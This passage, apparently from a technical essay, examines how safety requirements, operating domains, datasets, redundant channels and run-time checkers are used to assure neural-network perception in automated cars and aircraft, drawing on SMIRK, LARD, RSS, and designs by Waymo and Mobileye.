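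When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", rejects objects that don't look like the training data. The team considered two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something that isn't one. A driver can often make up for a missed pedestrian by braking, but can do very little about a sudden emergency stop.

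Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 simulated images:

| Requirement | Limit used in the test | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame windows with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

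Position errors stayed below 13 cm, against a limit of 50 cm, and the system processed images fast enough. The team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The requirement on five-frame windows comes closest to describing an encounter, and the results for it show how strongly the errors cluster. If errors were independent, the network's overall miss rate would lead to two or more misses in about 2 of every 100,000 windows, but the actual figure was about 130.

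The safety cage reduces one hazard but increases the other. Within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, whatever later frames contain. If the safety cage mistakes a real person for an anomaly, the errors across frames are therefore fully correlated by design.

Nearly all the extra misses involved men. Across all distances, misses of male pedestrians rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of female pedestrians rose from 74 to 87. This shows that a system with an acceptable average score can still repeatedly miss one person because of their appearance. It doesn't show that the system is bad at recognising men in general, because the verification images seem to contain just one simulated man, one woman and one child.

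The team also ran 25 complete braking scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK detected the pedestrian in the first possible frame every time, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car doing 58 km/h, which had barely slowed before the impact. In the other, the car braked from 40 km/h to 11 km/h before the impact. Both scenarios counted as passes because the test only required SMIRK to start braking. Even if all 25 had been a random sample of encounters and ended without a collision, the failure rate could still have been as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

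### Choosing how safe is safe enough

All these calculations depend on a choice of tolerable rate. In aviation, the severity table sets it, but car makers have to choose between criteria that lead to quite different rates.

The best-known criterion is positive risk balance, which requires an automated car to cause less harm than human drivers do. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) connects it to recommendations by a German government ethics commission in 2017. The US average is about one death per 100 million miles, or one per 3.3 million hours at an average of 30 mph, and the automated car has to do better. If every missed braking were fatal, one miss per ten million hours would by itself cause deaths at about a third of the US rate, and many other failures could also kill people.

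The UN's standard of a competent and careful driver is harder to meet. Suppose impaired or careless drivers do 10% of the driving and cause 40% of the deaths. The other drivers then average one death per 150 million miles, which becomes the target. These shares are invented, and no official figure exists.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for this standard or better, and for safer roads overall. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government's consultation on those principles, proposes judging cars by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to road conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the UK consultation was due to run until 9 September 2026, and the final text should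 go before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome.

Car safety standards require the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO 26262 defines by society's moral concepts rather than a number. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that manufacturers usually apply this test to one hazard at a time. A hundred hazards, each with an acceptable rate of one in ten million hours, have a combined rate of one in 100,000 hours. For this reason, UL 4600 recommends adding up the risks. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), European rules combine the absence of unreasonable risk with a human baseline, both in the EU's 2022 regulation and in UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping.

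A stricter approach is to require that no group ends up worse off. If automated cars cut total deaths from 100 to 60 but pedestrian deaths rose from 20 to 30, they would easily pass the average test but fail this one. This requirement is harder to check, though. If a group suffers a tenth of the deaths, its baseline is one death per billion miles, and showing that its risk has not risen takes about ten times as much driving as the average test does.

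(Other industries use different rules. Under GAMAB, described in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. If existing robotaxis count, the target gets harder every time they improve.)

The best argument for an average-based target is that more people would die while waiting for safer cars. If automated cars were 20% safer than the average driver and did a tenth of all driving, road deaths would fall by 2%, and each year spent perfecting the cars first would forgo that reduction. The UK government makes a similar argument against requiring them to be safer than a careful and competent driver. Crash statistics also give the average target a baseline that people can debate, while "careful" is a matter of judgement.

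But the baseline can be misleading. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national death rate for a car that drives only in particular places and conditions. A robotaxi that never leaves slow city streets should have fewer deaths per mile than the national average, regardless of how well it drives. Koopman and Widen add that robotaxis may attract passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars, so deaths could rise even if every robotaxi were safer than the average driver. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons could mask how human drivers vary with experience, impairment and conditions. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 were around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

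A good average safety record doesn't excuse a specific dangerous behaviour. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian, stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over, dragging them underneath. The US regulator has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall record when looking for defects like this. For instance, it has required a recall of driving software that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

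An average is a reasonable minimum for a fleet, but it does little to help engineers decide what the car must do when someone steps into the road. The careful-driver standard is more useful there because an assessor can apply it to a single encounter by asking whether a careful driver would have stopped. It doesn't specify how often the car may fall short, so the company also needs a tolerable rate for each hazard.

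### Requirements that look better than they are

A precise requirement can still have little to do with harm. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) criticises standard scores for treating all missed pedestrians alike, whether they are far away on the pavement or directly ahead. Salay and colleagues avoid this by counting only misses of the car in front. In aviation, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, consider a single score such as mAP insufficient for a network that spots other aircraft, and suggest separate limits on misses for different weather, light and distances. The network may then do worse in rare, less dangerous situations, but not when another aircraft is very close.

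Another risk is that a team measures what the network can do and then writes that down as the requirement. SMIRK's specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame windows, but the test used a limit of 3%. The result was 2.3%, so SMIRK passed the test without meeting its specification. The higher limit may have been deliberate or a mistake. The team took SMIRK's 93% threshold from an example in the safety guidance it followed and checked in simulation that it worked, but did not derive it from a tolerable crash rate.

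Reusing a threshold from another system is risky even when the original derivation was good. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the rule of nine plus five missed frames from Salay and colleagues to a different detector. The rule holds only if the tracking software, frame rate, speed and brakes match those in the original derivation, and a properly derived threshold should change when any of them does. If the network can't meet the threshold, the team can lower the car's speed, add a sensor or restrict where the car drives, rather than relaxing the threshold to fit the network.

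Some requirements are so vague that no test can show that a system fails them. For example, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians "irrespective of their appearance", but the requirement sets no limit on how much worse it may do for some people than for others. A testable version might require that no listed group have more than twice the overall miss rate. SMIRK would have failed that version because its miss rate for men was above the limit.

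A requirement with an exact number can be just as hard to refute. Showing a miss probability below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a miss. At one encounter per hundred hours, that is 30 million hours of driving. The team can stage or simulate encounters to reach that number sooner, or divide the miss-probability budget between parts whose failures it can show to be independent. Otherwise, the car could fall well short of the requirement for years without anyone finding out.

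## Defining the operating conditions and the data

A limit such as one missed person in 100,000 encounters applies only under stated conditions. A network that meets it on dry days might miss one person in fifty on a wet night. Engineers therefore list the conditions first and then collect data that covers them. If they leave a condition off the list, it will usually be missing from both the training images and the tests.

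### Writing an ODD

Much of the ODD for a runway-finding camera is geometric. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) defines a cone of positions from which an airliner could plausibly be landing, with limits on how far it may be tilted or turned, and provides a public set of runway images to cover that cone. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) revises the cone because parts of it led to unrealistic landings.

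| Condition | Ducoffe and colleagues | Bougacha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 5.3 km before the runway threshold to 150 m past it | 6 km to 280 m before the threshold |
| Vertical angle of the approach | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | 8° down to level | 15° down to 5° up |
| Roll (bank) | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
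| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | Up to 10° | Up to 24° far out, 18.5° close in |
| Runways the aircraft could be approaching | One | One or more |
| Light and weather | Clear daylight | Clear daylight |
| Markings | Striped threshold | Striped threshold |

The roll limit depends on distance, presumably because an aircraft 5 km out may still be turning towards the runway. Nearly every geometric limit changed in three years, even though the first team included Airbus engineers, so a company should expect to revise its own ODD too. Even the wider range excludes London City Airport, where aircraft descend at 5.5°. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025), a thesis proposing a method, points out that EASA does not prescribe a format for any of this.

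A robotaxi's ODD involves less geometry and more varied conditions. ISO 34503, the standard behind the ODD in Hawkins' road-sign example, groups these conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and moving elements (such as other traffic). For example, an ODD might allow driving on mapped streets inside a boundary, at up to 70 km/h, by day or night, in moderate rain but not snow, and only with every sensor working. These limits are fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to define a range for what pedestrians wear, carry or do.

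The network also needs its own ODD, defined in terms of the images it receives. EASA calls the system's conditions the operational domain and uses "ODD" for the learned component, while car engineers generally use "ODD" for the whole vehicle. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60°, so a typical 45-metre-wide runway seen from 6 km away is about seven pixels across. If the aircraft's conditions include distances up to 6 km, the network's must therefore include runways as narrow as seven pixels, and a blurred lens might make those pixels useless.

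EASA asks applicants to trace the network's operating conditions back to those of the system where the two correspond. If the aircraft may land at dusk but the network's ODD covers only daylight, something else has to guide the dusk landings. The network's range is occasionally wider than the system's, because training slightly beyond a limit can improve performance. Bougacha and colleagues separately label a band of positions just outside the cone, so developers can train with or without them.

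### What the data must satisfy

Engineers then turn the ODD into a set of data requirements. Completeness means having examples from every part of the ODD, and representativeness means having them in the proportions the aircraft will meet. These two requirements conflict. If one approach in 200 involves snow, a representative set of 10,000 images has only 50 with snow, which is too few to measure a low miss rate.

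*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) suggests including rare cases in the test set and weighting them by how often they occur in operation. Suppose half the test images show snow, but only 0.5% of real landings involve it. If the network misses the runway in 20% of the snow images and 1% of the others, the raw miss rate is 10.5%, while the weighted rate is about 1.1%. The team should also report the 20%, since the weighted average hides it.

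Labels have to be accurate, which depends partly on clear instructions. Hawkins requires each box to enclose the whole sign even if something covers part of it, so the labeller has to estimate where the hidden edge is. Traceability lets a team find which networks it trained on a label that later proves wrong. Durand and colleagues recommend version control for the images, the labels and details such as time and position.

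EASA requires that the test set share no image with the other sets, though it may relax this rule for less critical uses. If taken literally, the rule is too weak for video. At thirty frames a second, an airliner on approach moves only about two metres between frames, so a team that assigned frames at random would follow the rule as written but test the network on near-copies of its training images. Bougacha and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data by airport and reserving about half the airports for testing.

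It is difficult to check that a dataset covers all the operating conditions. One method that EASA describes divides each condition into ranges and counts the images for each combination of ranges. This works for conditions such as altitude or time of day, but nobody can list every background that might appear behind a runway.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, partly to find better methods. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that makes verification tools, carried it out. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness. The team tried several methods on aviation data:

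- Principal component analysis compresses each example to two or three numbers, so that an expert can plot the data and look for clusters and gaps.
- Entropy-based analysis looks for regions where the data are so complex that the set probably has too few examples.
- Neuron coverage measures how much of the network's internal machinery the data activate.

None of these methods directly measures completeness or representativeness. The MLEAP Consortium found that no tested method could isolate even some of the fifteen factors, and that all the results needed careful expert analysis. Some methods gave useful hints for tables and images, but tests on numerical representations of speech produced nothing helpful. The project recommends using the ODD to plan the data and the trained network's errors to find what the plan missed. This is sensible, but it gives an inspector an expert's opinion that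 the data are complete, whereas conventional software would come with a coverage figure.

### How many combinations to cover

Suppose a team lists ten conditions, such as light, rain and runway surface, and gives each five values. That makes 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, far too many to fly or photograph. In such cases, software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which means testing every combination of values for each pair of conditions. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, or 1,125 in total. A single scene contains 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover them all.

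Most combinations of three conditions remain untested, because there are 120 × 125 = 15,000 of them and forty scenes can contain at most 4,800. The network might work with low sun on a wet runway, low sun on worn markings, and worn markings on a wet runway, but fail when all three turn the runway into a bright strip with no visible stripes. Pairwise coverage also counts a pair as covered after one image, which is almost no evidence about the miss rate. It ignores order too, so it can miss a problem that may arise when a car leaves a dark tunnel into low sun, even if neither condition causes it alone.

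Hawkins goes further and requires data for every viable combination of conditions. The example has six conditions with three or four values each, giving 1,728 combinations but only 183 pairs of values. The data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. Spread evenly, the images would provide about 30 per combination, or 0.7 for each kind of sign in each combination. Excluding impossible combinations would reduce the total somewhat, but photographs alone still look insufficient to meet the requirement, even with only six conditions.

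### A runway data set and its gaps

The first LARD dataset has 14,433 training images of 32 runways at 16 airports, all made with Google Earth Studio. Its test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 other runways, plus about a hundred hand-labelled frames from real landing videos. Ducoffe and colleagues chose a few hundred images per training runway because thousands would have been too similar and a few dozen would have missed unusual positions.

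The original dataset covers only approaches with one possible landing runway and nothing blocking the view. Bougacha and colleagues point out that airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Their version covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, with images from Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators. They planned thirty positions for each of about 980 runways, which would have given nearly 150,000 images across the five sources. About 110,000 remained after they discarded faulty ones.

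The five sources mostly show the same positions, so the data is less varied than it sounds, with at most about 29,400 different positions. If a team divided each of the six geometric conditions into five ranges, there would be 15,625 combinations, with fewer than two positions each on average, even before the team split the positions between training and testing.

The cleaning may also have removed some real difficulties. Bougacha and colleagues left out airports with poor satellite imagery and discarded images with badly degraded or missing markings. This was reasonable because these were faults in the imagery, but real runways also have worn paint. Anyone using the data for a product would have to add examples of worn markings back.

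### What synthetic images can replace

Synthetic images are good for filling gaps in the camera positions and angles that a dataset covers. A generator can place the camera anywhere in the cone, calculate the label automatically and repeat the same view with different ground textures. It can also render situations that would be dangerous to stage, such as an approach at the edge of what the aircraft can safely fly.

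Simulated images can also help with conditions missing from the real data. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) combined flight-simulator images with a few labelled real ones and obtained accurate detection from standard networks. They also tested on night images, which the real data lacked, and found it useful to add domain adaptation, a way of reducing the effect of differences between simulated and real images.

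A synthetic image shows only what its maker put into it. Hawkins uses generative AI to help fill a shortage of heavy-rain images and checks a random sample of the results. A reviewer can reject rain that looks wrong but may not notice that real drops on the particular lens in use would blur a sign differently.

For these reasons, EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data as a supplement, and Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator. The hundred or so real frames in the first LARD set are too few for this. A network that found the runway in every frame could still miss up to 3% of runways, at 95% confidence, even if the frames were independent.

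### How bad data can pass its own tests

If an operating condition isn't listed, nobody writes a test for it, so no test fails. The missing condition might be a road closure marked with a few cones. In Hawkins' example, the car is for British roads, but the images come from Germany. The team removes the signs that Britain doesn't use, but the example doesn't mention adding British signs that Germany lacks. The team also merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class, which balances the data but adds no pictures of deer signs.

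Training and test labels can share the same errors. Bougacha and colleagues started from a public database in which runway corners were usually a few metres from their true positions. A three-metre error moves a corner in the image by less than half a pixel at 6 km, but by nine or ten pixels at 280 metres. They corrected the positions separately for each image source, using a network trained on 500 hand-labelled images to find the corners.

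The correction probably removed most of the error, but the same method produced the labels for both the training and the test airports. If it placed every corner slightly too far left, the runway finder would learn to do the same and get an excellent test score, but the aircraft would line up off-centre. More test images labelled in this way would not reveal the error, so the team would need an independent measurement, such as surveyed runway coordinates.

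A test set also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between networks. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a network, each with a true miss rate of 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each should miss about ten runways, but if their errors are unrelated, the luckiest will typically miss only about five. The team picks that version and, in good faith, reports a miss rate of 0.5%, half the true rate. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate quality or certification team keep the test set hidden from developers. A public set like LARD can't remain a reliable test for long, since any developer can download it and tune a network to it.

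### Can an open road have an ODD?

A critic could object that this approach works only where every relevant condition can be listed. Runways have standard markings and controlled traffic, and airports publish notices when lights fail or a runway closes. City streets have parades, escaped horses and people in costume, which a car can encounter on a clear day while driving within the speed limit. A robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) might therefore specify rain precisely but omit the hazard that causes a crash.

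The list may not need to be complete if the car can detect that it has left the ODD and respond safely. This common argument is convincing for heavy rain or an unmapped street, where engineers can set a threshold. It is much less convincing for a condition nobody has named, because the car may not detect that anything is wrong.

Companies can also expand the ODD in stages, starting with a few streets in good weather and adding more as evidence accumulates. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes a related method for cars that divides the ODD into small parts, each with its own limits and tests. A company could then start operating in one part at a time, so a mistake would affect fewer people.

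Staged expansion reveals common surprises quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The fleet will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average. After a million miles it will have met about ten kinds, and even if engineers fix all ten, 99% of the original risk remains. The objection that an ODD cannot list everything a robotaxi will meet is therefore correct. An ODD is still worth writing because it limits where the car may go and shows which conditions the team has tested. But the rest of the vehicle has to cope when the network meets something nobody listed.

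## Designing the system to tolerate the network's errors

Engineers have four ways to keep a network's error from causing a crash. They can give the network less to decide, add a second channel that works differently, check the output while the vehicle is moving, and provide a fallback that takes over when a check fails. The first is usually the cheapest, because it may need no new hardware.

### Giving the network less to decide

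The assurance level depends on what the aircraft does with the network's output, so the same network could need different levels in different uses. *Runway Sign Classifier* lists three uses for a network that reads airport signs. If it only displays signs to a pilot who is still looking out of the window, an error has a minor effect and level D is enough. If it sounds a warning or brakes the aircraft before it crosses a holding line without clearance, it needs level C. If it guides an aircraft that taxis itself, it needs level B or A.

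Durand and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a runway finder. In their illustrative hazard analysis, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and may occur at most once in a billion approaches, while failing to detect the runway is only major and may occur at most once in 10,000. The looser limit applies to the network because it doesn't operate the controls, and conventional software bounds and monitors its output. That limit allows 100,000 times as many failures, which is justified only if the conventional software catches bad output.

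Such software could easily reject a runway 200 metres wide, or one that jumps 50 metres sideways between frames. It would have much more trouble detecting that the network had picked the wrong one of two parallel runways, because the output would still have the right shape, lie at a plausible distance and move smoothly from frame to frame.

Car makers often limit how hard a system can steer or brake. A lane-keeping system, for example, may apply so little steering force that the driver can easily overpower it. These limits also make the system less effective when it acts correctly. An emergency brake limited to 4 m/s² does less harm after a false alarm than one that brakes at 8 m/s², but it needs 24 metres instead of 12 to stop from 50 km/h.

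### How much a second channel helps

A second channel is a separate way of doing the same job, such as a radar that also looks for the pedestrian. Suppose each of two channels fails once in 1,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that defeats the other channel as well. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

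0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about once in 20,000, or fifty times as often. Nearly all of these joint failures come from the shared cause, so making both channels fail a tenth as often would reduce joint failures only about tenfold, instead of a hundredfold. To stay within one missed pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, the engineers would have to get the shared portion below 1%.

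The benefit also depends on how the system combines the channels. In this table, each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one encounter in 1,000, and a shared cause makes every channel fail at once.

| The car brakes if | Misses, independent failures | Misses, 5% with a shared cause | False alarms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel reports a pedestrian | 1 in 1,000 | – | 1 in 1,000 |
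| Either of two does | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Both of two do | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any of three does | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 333 |
| At least two of three do | 1 in 333,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 333,000 |

When the channels miss pedestrians for the same reason, adding a third channel barely reduces the misses. The third channel is still worth having because a majority vote removes most false alarms with little loss of protection.

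Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested how often different networks fail on the same inputs. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and simple pictures, then measured the correlation between each pair's errors. Independent errors would give a correlation of 0, and a correlation of 1 means that the two networks always fail together. Networks trained on the same data had a correlation of about 0.71 on letters and 0.74 on pictures. Training them on separate data reduced this to 0.58 and 0.65. Giving them different architectures or starting weights made hardly any difference.

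These correlations are high. Each of the letter networks with separate data was wrong about 10% of the time, so both would have been wrong on about 1% of letters if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.58 implies about 6.5%. The correlation was highest, close to 1, on the images where the networks were most confident, so comparing the two outputs would be least useful there.

The team then trained the networks to make different mistakes. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks got worse. Showing each network the same three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a crude imitation of different sensors, worked better, though the errors were still far from independent. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that none of this applies directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ from each other much more than two views of a digit do.

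Programs written independently by people can also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programmers worked separately from one specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and also found substantial common failures.

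Proving that two channels are nearly independent takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. By Gottschalk and colleagues' calculation, showing that the correlation is low enough to support a joint failure rate of one in a million takes roughly three million independent encounters, even if the true correlation is zero. This removes the main attraction of redundancy for testing, which was that a team could test each channel a few thousand times and multiply the failure rates.

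Using physically different sensors gives engineers a better reason to expect different errors than using different networks does. Low sun can blind a camera but does not affect radar. However, a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar, and if the labelling instructions for both sensors omit people in wheelchairs, both networks may miss them. Engineers therefore have to look for shared causes one by one, including shared power supplies, maps, labels and requirements, and be suspicious of any calculation that multiplies failure rates.

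### Two networks for airport signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and their co-authors have shown how this kind of redundancy can help with certification. Their earlier study, at level D, treated the trained network as low-level requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues decided against treating the weights as a configuration file. DO-178C allows such files, but developers must then verify all the behaviour that results from their contents, which is impractical for anything as large as a big network, though feasible for a small table of settings.

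At level C the low-level requirements do apply, so the team changed the system instead of trying to explain the network. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, two networks detect signs in the same camera image. One is a YOLOv2 network built in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is a Faster R-CNN network built in Python by a different person and trained on images from the X-Plane simulator. The requirements also call for different computer hardware, although the study did not install the software on an aircraft computer.

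A monitor compares the two outputs. It passes on the first network's result if both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place, and otherwise marks the output as invalid. "Roughly the same place" means that the area shared by the two boxes is at least 32% of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size can meet this limit while sharing slightly less than half their area. The limit is probably strict enough to establish that both networks found the same sign, but it would be much too loose for steering towards a runway.

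The team argued that, with this arrangement, each network needs only level D while the system as a whole meets level C. It examined 23 objectives that apply at level C, satisfied 14 directly and covered another four by testing the model instead of the final program. For the remaining five, which include traceability and structural coverage, it relied on the architecture. The networks were no easier to interpret, but the team could argue that the second network and the monitor might make this acceptable.

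The team had no measurement of how often both networks make the same mistake. All the images came from simulators, and both sets covered the same three airports and the same list of weather conditions. Both networks could easily misread a worn or temporary sign. The separate programming languages protect against coding errors, but those are not the main concern with a neural network.

The monitor also makes the system less available. The team set the monitor's threshold so that the system would give an output at least 95% of the time, which allows it to give none for up to one sign in twenty. A pilot can read those signs, but an aircraft taxiing by itself would need another way to read them, so stricter comparisons alone wouldn't make the design suitable for autonomous use.

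### A complex function with a simple checker

Engineers can check a neural network with a second network or with the Simplex pattern, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. In this pattern, a complex function, such as a neural network, normally controls the vehicle. A much simpler program checks its commands, and a trusted fallback takes over if a command fails the check. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 adapts the pattern to aircraft under the name run-time assurance. Engineers develop the checker and the fallback as rigorously as the hazard requires, and can then accept less evidence about the complex function.

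The checker has to intervene while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h towards a stopped lorry, and the fallback needs half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car would travel 7 metres before braking and 24 metres while braking. The checker must therefore reject any command that would take the car within 31 metres of the lorry at that speed, not only commands whose planned path touches the lorry.

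Runtime checks work well when an answer is easier to check than to find. Planning a route through a busy junction is difficult, but checking that the planned path stays clear of every known object takes only some geometry. Perception is harder to check because there is no simple test for whether an image contains a pedestrian. If there were, engineers would use it instead of the network. Runtime checks on perception therefore tend to be either a second detector, which can fail for the same reasons as the first, or a monitor that estimates whether the network is likely to be wrong.

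(For a few problems, engineers can find every error in advance and store the corrections in a lookup table, as Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did for aircraft collision avoidance. There are far too many possible camera images for that.)

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known rule for checking a car's plans is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the Israeli company Mobileye proposed in 2017. It defines, among other things, how far a car must stay behind the one in front:

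d = v₁t + ½at² + (v₁ + at)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ is the speed of the car in front, and t is the response time. The formula assumes the worst permitted behaviour. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. The car behind accelerates at a for the whole response time, and then brakes at b, the least braking the rule requires.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 s to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at at least 4 m/s². The car in front brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the car behind covers 15.25 metres before it brakes, by which time it is travelling at 31 m/s, and then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 56.25 metres. The required gap is the difference, 79 metres.

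If the gap falls below this distance, the car behind must start braking at b or harder once the response time is over. As long as it does, and the car in front brakes no harder than assumed, the car behind can't run into it. This is mathematically proven, and it holds however complicated the planning software is.

The required gap depends heavily on the chosen numbers. If the car behind also brakes at 8 m/s², it falls from 79 metres to 19. A company can defend the shorter gap by pointing to its cars' brakes, but they may not perform that well on a wet road. The company will also be tempted to choose the shorter gap because other drivers will keep moving into a 79-metre one, forcing the car to drop back each time.

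RSS can protect against a bad plan, but it also assumes that the list of objects from perception is accurate. If the system estimates that the car ahead is doing 30 m/s when it is doing 25, it will accept a gap of 79 metres when the required gap is 96. If the network misses the car ahead completely, the software has no distance to check and the plan passes.

### Noticing that the network may be wrong

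An input monitor is meant to detect images unlike those the network was trained on. This matters because most classifiers have no "don't know" output (Doran, 2020, *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*).

Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, developed a related check for aerospace. For each image, their program makes many slightly altered copies, runs the network on all of them and counts how often the label stays the same. If the count is above a threshold, the program accepts the label. Otherwise, it flags the image for a human expert. The check tests local robustness during operation, on the actual image, and doesn't require a proof about the whole network.

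To set the threshold, the team took images that the network labelled correctly and made adversarial versions, with tiny changes chosen to cause errors. They then looked for the settings that best separated the two groups, using different thresholds for different labels. In tests on standard image-classification networks, the method detected adversarial images very reliably in some categories. Katz and colleagues hope the method could eventually satisfy level A.

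That seems optimistic for a camera on an aircraft. The method catches labels that change when the image changes slightly, but a network may be consistently wrong about a runway in fog. With 100 copies of each image at 30 frames a second, the computer would also have to run the network 3,000 times a second. Nobody has time to consult a human expert about a frame in the last few seconds of a landing.

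All input monitors produce false alarms, which become the main problem when the events they are meant to detect are rare. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of ordinary scenes. Out of a million scenes, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 10,000. If the car makes an emergency stop for every flag, more than 99% of its stops will be unnecessary, and some will cause rear-end crashes. The safety cage in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had a milder version of this problem when it rejected thousands of real pedestrians.

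Engineers can make false alarms less disruptive by choosing a gentler response. A car that slows from 50 to 40 km/h when a monitor signals slight uncertainty can tolerate many more false alarms than one that stops. Slowing down also gives the network more frames in which to detect a pedestrian, although it won't help if the network never detects that person.

### What Waymo, Mobileye and Nvidia have built

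Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses most of these methods together. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), its cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, and use a detailed map as another input. A separate validation layer checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision.

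Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model whose planned path other software can check while the car is driving. Waymo trains the model end to end, so training can adjust every part of it to reduce errors in the final path. The model must also produce explicit lists of objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which the other software can compare with the path.

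This is a sensible compromise, but Waymo describes the validation layer as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning and generative AI, so it isn't the simple checker of the Simplex pattern. The layer may also fail for the same reasons as the driver it checks, because one part of the model generates both the paths and some of the signals for validating them. If the model's combined sensor processing misses a pedestrian, both could be wrong. Neither post explains whether the layer has any perception of its own. Waymo's simulator and its automated critic, which grades the driving, also come from the same underlying model. This could bias the critic's grades. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

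Mobileye designs its system around separate sensing channels. *True Redundancy* describes two development cars, one that drives on cameras alone and one that drives on radar and lidar alone. In the finished car, the camera system is the main one and the other is a backup. Each system builds its own model of the surroundings, and Mobileye applies RSS to each model separately. The company then multiplies the two systems' probabilities of missing a critical object to estimate the probability for the whole car.

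The product of the two miss rates is correct only if the misses are independent. The company's two separate test fleets are a good way to measure how often each system fails. But if the camera car and the lidar car are on different roads, the company can't tell from their records how often both systems would miss the same person. To measure that, it has to run both systems in one car and compare them scene by scene.

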